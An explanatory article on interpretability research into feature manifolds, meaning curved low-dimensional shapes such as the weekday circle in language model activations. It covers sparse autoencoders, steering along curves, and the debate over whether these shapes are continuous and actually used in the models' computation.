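# Feature manifolds: whether geometry gives a shorter description of what a language model represents

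## Directions, features and curved shapes in a model's activations

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved shape on which a neural network represents the values of one concept. In the standard example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Feature manifolds are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its output from the numbers inside it. Researchers in this field have mostly described those numbers using long lists of separate features, each a direction in space. They disagree about whether a single shape like the weekday circle can replace a good part of such a list and so give a shorter account of what the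 model represents.

### The residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The dominant design is the transformer, a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3) that turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and then keeps adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back in. After layer ℓ the vector is therefore just a sum:

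h_ℓ = h₀ + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added,

where h₀ is the token's starting vector. Attention layers bring in information from other token positions, while the layers between them (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform each position by itself. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

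Because the residual stream is purely additive, rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect the 512th entry, for example, to mean anything in particular. If the activations have readable structure, it lies in directions and regions of the space. The space is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

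### Features as directions

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers noticed that in some word vectors "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one fixed arrow led from male to female. (How well this works depends a lot on what one tests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75 percent on one set of such analogies and below 30 percent on a larger one.)

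Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the intuition into a general claim. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ, and if several features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation is

a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

They expect this mainly because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out in one step a feature that lies along a direction. A feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to extract.

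This is the linear representation hypothesis, which has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak version, that some are. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was never among the "some". They want every claim of this kind to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to tell black stones from white ones were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while those trained to tell "my" stones from "yours" reached 99 percent at one of the middle layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their color, which the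 researchers had tried first.

A second ambiguity matters more for curved shapes. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledges that the 2022 definition combined two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the model combines them by adding them, and a feature that is more strongly present has a longer vector in the same direction. A circle of weekdays calls only the first claim into question, and Olah considers the second much deeper.

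### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions. Because the directions overlap, a feature that is present also produces a weak signal for many others, which is called interference. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time, because the weak signals then rarely add up.

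Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that its best-known sign, single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can also arise when a model has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately.

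If activations are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to recover the directions by training a second network for the purpose. A sparse autoencoder does this. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ zD

where D, the dictionary, is a table with one direction per row, and z lists how strongly each row contributes. D has many more rows than x has entries, sometimes millions. The entries of z are never negative and nearly all of them are zero. To compute z, the autoencoder multiplies x by a learned matrix and sets every negative result to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error ‖x − zD‖² plus a penalty on z, commonly the sum of its entries. (A penalty on the number of active entries would be closer to the aim, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow.) The rows of D have a fixed length of one, because otherwise the network could cheat by shrinking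 z and stretching the rows to compensate.

If x has 4,096 numbers and z has 50 nonzero entries, the autoencoder replaces x with 50 pairs, each a row number and a strength. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given row is active and try to name it. One well-known dictionary feature, in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each entry is a single direction with a non-negative strength, so the dictionary needs several entries to cover a curve.

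### Looking and intervening

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of vectors spreads most, then the direction of next most spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers found most of the curved shapes by plotting the first two or three of these components. Jeffrey Elman used PCA on a recurrent network's hidden states in 1991 to follow their path as the network processed a sentence. Olah warns that the components discarded as noise may help keep the points on the shape apart.

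A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the rest of the network may not use it. Lee and colleagues argue that much of the literature blurs this distinction.

A circle in a PCA plot is evidence about what a model stores, but evidence about what it computes with has to come from intervening on its activations, by patching or steering. Patching takes all or part of an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a paper on how models process sentiment, describes the usual procedure: run the model on a corrupted input, restore the clean activations at one layer at a time, and see which layers bring back the clean output. Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs, typically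 the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, to see how the output shifts. It relies directly on the linear representation hypothesis and shares its weaknesses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several, including directions that change between layers or languages.

### Seven days, arranged in three ways

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. A model could give each day its own direction, at right angles to the other six. It could put the days at equal steps along a line. Or it could put day k on a circle, at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), so that Monday sits at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The distances come out very differently. (The scale of each row is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

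| Arrangement | Dimensions | Monday to Tuesday | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven orthogonal directions | 7 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Seven points on a line | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Seven points on a circle | 2 | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.87 |

With orthogonal directions, Sunday is exactly as far from Monday as every other day is, and nothing in the geometry reflects the order of the week. On the line there is an order, but Sunday and Monday are the two days furthest apart, which is wrong for most purposes. Only on the circle are they neighbours, at the same distance as Monday and Tuesday. The circle also makes "the next day" a single operation: rotate by a seventh of a turn, whatever the day. On the line one adds 1, except on Sunday, when one must subtract 6. (A linear map can also take each of the seven orthogonal directions to the next. It needs a 7 × 7 matrix where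 the circle needs a 2 × 2 one, and the distances give no hint of which day comes next.)

The circle also has drawbacks. Suppose a neuron detects Monday by measuring how far an activation points in Monday's direction. With orthogonal directions, it gets 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day. On the circle, it gets 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative values for the rest. A threshold can still single out Monday, but a smaller amount of noise can cause an error. On the line, no single threshold can isolate Thursday, because any threshold that admits Thursday also admits every day on one side of it.

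A linear probe that predicts the day's number k succeeds perfectly when the days lie along a line. It also succeeds perfectly when each day has its own orthogonal direction, because it only has to give direction k the weight k. When the days lie on a circle, the probe can explain at most about two thirds of the variance, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 between two neighbouring points. So a good score from a linear probe does not show that the values lie along a line, and the representation may be orderly even if the score is mediocre.

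A plain circle works for seven values but not for 150, because neighbouring points would then have a cosine similarity above 0.999 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones). Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) discuss the general problem in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. For a count from 1 to N, N orthogonal dimensions are more than necessary, but a single dimension has too little room to keep the values apart. The model they studied represents the count on a curve that bends through a few dimensions, which keeps its points apart.

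### Intrinsic and extrinsic dimension

Such a curve has both an intrinsic and an extrinsic dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its extrinsic dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 (the angle) and extrinsic dimension 2 (the plane). A helix also has intrinsic dimension 1, but its extrinsic dimension is 3. This distinction clears up some confusion over whether a circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues call their weekday circle linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

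A feature can be present more or less strongly. In Olah's account, strength is distance from the zero point, and a change of meaning, such as from Monday to Tuesday, is a change of angle. Each point on the weekday circle is the tip of a ray, and the whole circle shrinks towards zero as the feature weakens. Gurnee and colleagues leave strength out when they count intrinsic dimension, so a weekday circle counts as one-dimensional even though its scaled copies fill a disc. Olah suggests thinking of the result as a continuous family of one-dimensional features, with no reason to single out any of them as the real one.

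### Sums of shapes

An activation usually carries many things at once. To allow for that, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the sum of directions to what they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here each mᵢ is a point on the i-th manifold, fᵢ places that manifold in activation space, and the sum runs over the few manifolds that are active for the input at hand. For the sentence "it froze on Monday", x might be the sum of a point on a weekday circle, a point on a temperature curve and some contribution from "past tense". If a manifold is a ray, fᵢ(mᵢ) is just a fixed direction times a strength. If all of them are rays, the formula collapses into a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …, and the linear representation hypothesis is back as a special case. (Bhalla and colleagues give a ray dimension 1, so they do count strength, unlike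 Gurnee and colleagues.)

For a weekday circle of radius r, one can write the placement out as

f(θ) = r(cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · v₂) + b,

with θ the angle, v₁ and v₂ two perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, and b a shift of the centre within their plane. The model needs one number, θ, to specify the day, and two dimensions of the stream to hold it. Superposition carries over as well. It arises when the extrinsic dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the stream has. Bhalla and colleagues are explicit that they adopt the formula to have something exact to reason about, and that they do not claim real networks obey it.

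They write that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope" in this literature. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough on any point, and a smooth manifold has no corners or breaks. They describe curved, low-dimensional structures on which representations appear to lie, but whether these meet the strict definition is an open problem. For example, the names of the weekdays give a researcher seven clusters of points. Anyone can draw a circle through seven clusters, so experiments are needed to test whether the model represents anything meaningful on the arcs between them.

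## Three views of what the geometry is worth

Researchers who agree that the weekday clusters form a ring can still disagree about how much the ring helps someone understand the model. Some want shapes like this to replace directions as the basic units of interpretation. Others treat the shape and the list of features as two descriptions of the same object, with different uses. More sceptical researchers point out that a model may arrange its activations in a striking shape without using that shape to compute anything. Researchers don't divide neatly into these groups, and several have co-written papers supporting both enthusiastic and sceptical views.

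### Shapes as the basic units

The strongest claims for geometry come from *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a series of posts by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods. The opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, compares neural networks to ordinary software. Programs compute with data structures such as stacks and lookup tables, and someone who didn't know what bits are could only partly work out how a laptop sorts a list. Goodfire argues that geometric shapes are the data structures of neural networks, so nobody can fully explain a network's computations, or the behavior they produce, without knowing the shapes that go in and come out. The post cites examples beyond language, including colors in image models and a surface that represents the whole tree of life in a model trained on genomes.

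Its worked example is a small model of a car in a valley. The researchers trained the model to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. When they plotted the model's vectors for images of the car, the vectors formed a curved string, with nearby positions of the car next to each other. They fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved the activation along it, and the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two positions instead, the image became garbled on the way. Some of these lines happened to cross another part of the string, and there the car jumped to the corresponding place. So even a quantity as simple as position, which is a single number, need not lie along a straight line. (The example is a favorable one. A car's position really is continuous, and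 a simulator can produce an image for any point on the curve. Nobody can do the same for the gap between Monday and Tuesday.)

Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, use curved geometry to explain three common complaints about sparse autoencoders. One is that two training runs often produce different dictionaries, which is a problem for anyone who takes each entry to be a real feature of the model. But both dictionaries could describe the same object, such as a circle centred on zero. Because strengths cannot be negative, an autoencoder needs at least three directions to rebuild every point on the circle, for instance three that are 120 degrees apart. If all three are turned by 40 degrees, they rebuild the circle just as well, so two runs could learn dictionaries with no directions in common.

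Another complaint is that steering with a single dictionary feature often does little or makes the output incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues reply that a single feature pushes the activation off the manifold. Suppose the days of the week lie on an ideal circle and a dictionary feature points at Thursday. Adding that feature at full strength to a Monday activation gives a vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as either of the original two. Getting to Thursday requires following the circle or removing Monday while adding Thursday.

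The last complaint is about automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a feature. Goodfire illustrates the problem with a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end, through "car", to "wire" at the other. The autoencoder rebuilds this curve from 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the boundaries between HTML tags. None of the labels mentions rhyme. Someone who read all 23 might come close to guessing it, since most of them name words or syllables that contain "or", but couldn't learn from them that the curve runs from good rhymes to bad ones.

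This reasoning shows that curved geometry would produce all three symptoms, but not that it is their main cause in practice. On instability, Bhalla and colleagues claim only that it *can* arise this way. They also grant that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations well must have preserved their geometry, but object that it scatters the geometry over many entries. One can regroup the entries afterwards, but they call this "a workaround, not a solution" and want new methods that look for geometric objects from the start. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* is milder. It recommends keeping sparse autoencoders to break activations into parts, and it describes finding the manifolds as "only half the battle", because one must still work out what the network does with them.

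Goodfire has since built a method of the kind Bhalla and colleagues asked for. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its units are blocks of directions that switch on together. The technical paper is *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Each block spans a small flat subspace, which can contain a curve or a surface. In the image model DINOv3, most of the concepts the method found took up two to four dimensions. But a method that searches for multidimensional units is likely to report some, and Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge this by calling any such method a hypothesis about how a model structures its representations.

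### One object, two descriptions

Chris Olah argues that the circular features Engels and colleagues published in 2024 change rather little. In "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he points out that a model can still add and scale a circular feature, which he considers the deeper part of linearity. Researchers would have to reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights, if representations did not add and scale. But if some features merely have more than one dimension, most existing work carries over, and Olah thinks it might even get easier.

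He extends this to the usual evidence for features as directions. A probe that detects Tuesday would also work if the days of the week lay on a circle, because it picks out the ray through Tuesday. A steering vector works for a similar reason. These results are evidence that features can be added and scaled, but they don't show how many dimensions a feature has.

Even if a circle is also a family of one-dimensional features, Olah tentatively suggests that continuity could make the shape the better description. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature rather than a set of separate ones that happen to occur together. He says he is not at all confident that any of the definitions will last.

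Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, later worked the idea out on a real case, in a study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Ten dictionary features, each active over a range of values, describe this count, and so does a single curve. Both descriptions are correct and, apart from reconstruction error, complete. Similarly, one can give a car's position on a road by naming the nearest milestones and how close each one is, or by giving the number of kilometres from the start. One can also describe the model's operations in two ways, either by listing how strongly each feature excites or inhibits every other, or by saying that part of the network rotates one curve until it lines up with another.

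The two accounts differ in length. Suppose ten features encode the character count and another ten encode the width of the line. A table of their interactions has a hundred entries, which the geometric account replaces with one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the needless complexity of a description that is true but misses structure in the model. They still consider any true and understandable description a real achievement, especially since dictionary learning can find one automatically. They also think that hierarchies among features, or large-scale patterns in the weights, might reduce the tax in other cases.

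The team probably would not have found the curve without the features. They first tried using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They had not yet separated the number of characters so far from the width of the line, so they did not know what to look for. They also looked in the wrong places, because they did not expect the model to represent the width only at the newline tokens, and their first probes fitted a straight line. Dictionary features require no such guesses, but dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them did not show how they differed. The team found the differences by testing the features on synthetic text with known line widths. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that they were pieces of one curve.

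Working out the geometry took researchers a lot of time, and Gurnee and colleagues call their result an existence proof more than a general recipe. A character count is a known quantity, so they could average the activations for each value from 1 to 150 and look at the resulting path. This is much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to put on a scale. They relied on features alone for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as planning the next word.

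One of their findings fits poorly with the explanation that Bhalla and colleagues give for unstable dictionaries. When they compared dictionaries of different sizes, they found counting features that covered very similar ranges, and concluded that this way of dividing the curve is "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line anchors the division. A circle has no start, so both groups may be right about their own examples, but one cannot assume that a curve will make a dictionary unstable.

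### A shape the model may not use

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) begins with how researchers obtain these curves. They collect activations for a limited number of values, average them, and draw a smooth curve through the averages, so the parts of the curve between the averages come from the fitting method. For the days of the week, there are 360 ways to join the seven averages in a closed loop, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop follows the calendar. The order of the days therefore comes from the model, but it is an arrangement of only seven points.

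Gupta and colleagues use the term *continuous manifold assumption* for the belief that every point on such a curve stands for a meaningful value. They argue that supporting it requires showing that activations between the known points occur on natural inputs and affect the model's behavior as intermediate values should. Otherwise, steering along the curve may take the model through states that have no meaning, even though their coordinates are exact. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring, but they do not call the circle spurious. They tested only weekdays, which are discrete to begin with and so may be especially likely to look discrete inside a model. They leave continuous concepts such as color to later work.

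A shape might also be continuous and still play no part in a given calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum into a month. A circle of months is present at the word "August", but the model does not find the answer by turning it. Feucht and colleagues had good reason to expect that it would, because small transformers trained only on modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock) do compute with periodic representations.

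This paper shares most of its authors with the one by Bhalla and colleagues, and Goodfire presents the result in its series as a success for geometry. There is a case for this view, because the model represents the numbers it adds on separate circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. But a researcher who had seen only the circle of months, and assumed the model used it to compute the answer, would have been wrong.

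### The points in dispute

Six questions separate these positions, and an answer to one need not settle the others.

1. Is the shape continuous? If nothing meaningful lies between the weekdays, a circle is still a compact record of where seven points are, but it adds no values that the seven did not already supply.

2. Does the model compute with the shape? The line-breaking study is the most detailed case for it, and the months are a case against. The answer can differ between tasks within one model, so evidence has to name the task as well as the shape.

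3. Where does the shape come from? Goodfire traces the circle of months to text, in which neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, and takes this as the reason that a model's geometry mirrors the world. Gupta and colleagues cite the same kind of explanation as a ground for caution, since correlations in the training data could produce a circle whether or not the model computes with it. Gurnee and colleagues emphasize a different pressure, the need to keep many values distinguishable in few dimensions.

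4. Does geometry extend to categories? One can move along a scale of temperatures, but there is no obvious scale from "mammal" to "fish". Goodfire includes family trees among the structures it expects models to mirror, while Gurnee and colleagues list hierarchy among the other tools that might be needed where no curve is available. If only ordered quantities form useful shapes, most of a dictionary with millions of entries may have to stay a list.

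5. How many dictionary features does one shape replace? The number might be ten, or it might keep rising as the dictionary grows, with each larger dictionary cutting the same curve into finer pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapt a mathematical model of how a network allocates its capacity to study how manifolds affect this growth. In the second case a large dictionary would make a model look more complicated than it is.

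6. Does the total description shrink? Replacing ten features with a curve saves nothing if it takes just as much information to specify the curve, the subspace that contains it and the errors it leaves. Minimum description length, a standard measure from information theory, counts the account and its errors together. Fel and colleagues report that their blocks do better on this measure than single directions do, but they tested image models. For language models, the complexity tax argument rests mainly on a case in which people already knew the quantity and could plot it.

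## The circle of days and months: a continuous scale or separate points

The weekday circle has let researchers test whether a shape is continuous more directly than any other feature manifold has. If the circle is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something in the model, perhaps late Monday night or uncertainty about which of the two days it is.

### What makes a circle a single feature

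Any two features give a two-dimensional picture when someone plots them together, so a plane full of points doesn't yet show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues wanted a criterion that would rule such accidents out. They define a feature as a function f that turns some of the possible inputs into a vector, and they call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

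- The parts are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example, if knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b). Here δ(b) puts all its weight on b = 0, so a share w of the points lies in a smaller space where b is absent. "Breed of dog" is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because only one of those directions is active at a time.

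A feature is irreducible if it cannot be split in either way. A circle of evenly spread points is irreducible because, however one turns the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each one with a score. The separability index is

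S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a tells you about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A low score means that the parts are nearly independent. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions this amounts to laying a thin straight band across the plot so that it catches as many points as possible. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which makes half the band's width a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from its centre line. A high score means that the feature is close to a mixture.

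Idealised cases show how much the mixture index depends on continuity. On a perfectly even circle, the best band contains about 22 percent of the points. If the points sit in seven tight, equally common clusters, it contains two of the seven, or 29 percent. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, it contains 86 percent, because each direction is zero on six days out of seven. The test therefore easily distinguishes a circle from a set of perpendicular directions, but hardly distinguishes a continuous ring from seven points on one. Read literally, the strict definition would even count seven exact points as a mixture, since a line through any two of them holds two sevenths of the distribution. Engels and colleagues say that their scores don't require continuity, though points between the days would lower the mixture index further.

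### How the circles turned up

They then searched for irreducible features using sparse autoencoders. Suppose a model has a circular feature. Two dictionary entries at right angles could span its plane, but most points would need both, and the autoencoder's training penalises every active entry. It does better to learn many entries that point in different directions within the plane, each of which reconstructs nearby points almost alone. These entries have high cosine similarity to their neighbours, so a researcher can find the group by linking every pair of entries whose similarity exceeds some threshold and collecting those connected directly or through other entries.

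For each group, Engels and colleagues ran the autoencoder on a large body of text, set all entries outside the group to zero, and examined the reconstruction from the remaining entries. They used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and the months.

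The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity, which showed up in the plots as the radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole object as a cone.

Engels and colleagues had spotted these examples by eye, and they used the scores to check whether an automatic search could have found them. When they multiplied the two scores, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. Another way of combining the scores put the months at 105th. These rankings are good enough to make the search practical, but many groups that nobody could interpret scored as high or higher. They don't know whether those groups are real features that they failed to understand, whether their clustering missed other features, or whether there aren't many multidimensional features to find.

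In separate experiments, Engels and colleagues studied what Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for by intervening on them while the models worked out calendar sums. They also ran one short test of whether the circle of days is continuous. In their plots the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, so they tried to produce points between them. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the activations at layer 30, and projected them onto the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

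They took this as evidence that the model can place intermediate times at the expected positions on the circle. The evidence is suggestive, but they only looked at where the points fell. They didn't compare the shifts with shifts other adverbs might cause, or test whether moving a point along the circle changes how the model interprets the time.

### Steering along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing intervention. Goodfire published a post about the work in May 2026, on the same day as the opening post of its series. The method for the weekdays is as follows.

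1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B all 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32. The model is about to give its answer there, so the activation mostly reflects the answer.
2. Keep the 64 principal components with the most variance, and average the activations of all questions that have the same correct answer. This gives seven average points, or centroids.
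3. Work out each centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components, and fit a periodic cubic spline. This is a chain of short cubic curves that join smoothly and close into a loop. It passes exactly through all seven centroids.
4. To steer from Monday to Thursday, take 50 points along the loop between the two. In a run on some other question, overwrite the 64 components with each point in turn, leave the rest of the activation alone, and let the last layers finish.
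5. Record the probabilities that the model then gives to the seven days, plus one figure for all other tokens together.

For comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues also steered in a straight line from one centroid to the other. Probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the question became more likely than any single answer.

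To measure this, they built a second curve from the model's ordinary answers. They averaged its output probabilities for each correct day, took square roots, and fitted another spline through the results. After taking square roots, the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities is the Hellinger distance, a sensible measure of how much they differ. This curve is also a loop in calendar order, because when the model's probability isn't all on one day, most of the remainder goes to the neighbouring days.

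They compared the two curves in two ways. First, they correlated distances to test whether days far apart in activation space are also far apart in output space. Second, they added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve during steering. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet ("starting at letter M, we increment by two") and people's ages.

| Concept | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
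|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary ones. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve, matching it with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was similar for months (0.75) and letters (0.78), but looser for ages (0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line). This is probably their best evidence, since the optimisation used no information about the activation curve.

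In another experiment, they went beyond curves by assigning nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and giving Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The model learned from the walk alone which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a surface with the layout of the grid. Steering across that surface could change either the horizontal or the vertical position in the grid without affecting the other. The distance correlations were 0.99 for distances along the surface and 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a 9 × 9 cylinder, they were 0.99 and 0.81.

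Wurgaft and colleagues also applied the method to the small model of a car in a valley, where the figures were 0.996 and 0.06. The 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because they computed the "output" there from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve. The outputs and activations were therefore bound to agree to some extent. The decoded pictures of the car moving smoothly are stronger evidence.

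The comparison with straight-line steering wasn't quite fair either. Steering along the curve replaced only 64 components and kept everything else the activation contained about the question, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. That could explain some of the difference in the table, but it wouldn't explain why probability jumps between distant days.

A more basic difficulty for the question of continuity is that both weekday curves are splines through seven averages. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the experiment compares an interpolated activation with an interpolated set of probabilities. The two correspond, which shows that the curves have matching shapes and that the activation can be moved from one day to another without making the output incoherent. It doesn't show that the model ever produces the halfway activation on its own, or that anything earlier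 in the network could use it.

### A quantity that really is continuous

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve that the list came from. The paper calls these probabilities the model's belief. A researcher can set the curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ to any value and produce a matching list, so both quantities certainly have intermediate values.

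Sarfati and colleagues held σ at 100, raised μ from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and found that the activations traced a smooth, strongly bent curve. Varying σ with μ held at 500 produced another such curve. They saw similar curves in other models of the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell the nine values of μ apart, which reached 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. The direction for each value was similar to those for its neighbours, and the similarity faded gradually with distance. A classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 was poor at separating values further along. So μ is easy to read along a straight line locally, but no single line works for the whole range. They note that classifiers for cats, dogs and horses would not be expected to change this gradually.

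A steering experiment then showed the weekday result more clearly. The researchers started with activations for μ = 300 and moved them halfway towards those for μ = 700, aiming for a bell curve with mean 500 and the same spread. Moving in a straight line shifted the output's mean but also made the distribution much too wide, while moving along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. The correct output for the halfway point is known here, because a list of numbers with mean 500 produces it without steering.

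Still, without intervention, the model's activations don't necessarily follow this curve as they move between the settled states it connects. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread grew and took about another 300 tokens to come back down. The activations took a detour through wide distributions, which makes sense because the new numbers contradicted the model's earlier predictions. After several switches back and forth, the detour got shorter.

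Mean and spread also didn't behave as separate features, because adding a step along one curve to a step along the other didn't accurately predict the activation for a pair of values. A full description therefore needs a two-dimensional surface, which takes more information to specify than two curves but still far less than a separate entry for every pair. Sarfati and colleagues caution that these results concern lists of numbers, and that a continuous scale is harder to find in ordinary language.

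### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues went back to the weekdays and asked what happens if one steers much earlier in the network. They fitted the same kind of spline in Llama-3.1-8B, but used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They preferred these to calendar questions because a calendar question pushes the model to name a day, which could make its behavior look discrete for reasons that have nothing to do with the circle. (At the point where they measured the output, the seven weekday names had 74 percent of the probability in the questions and 2 percent in the sentences.)

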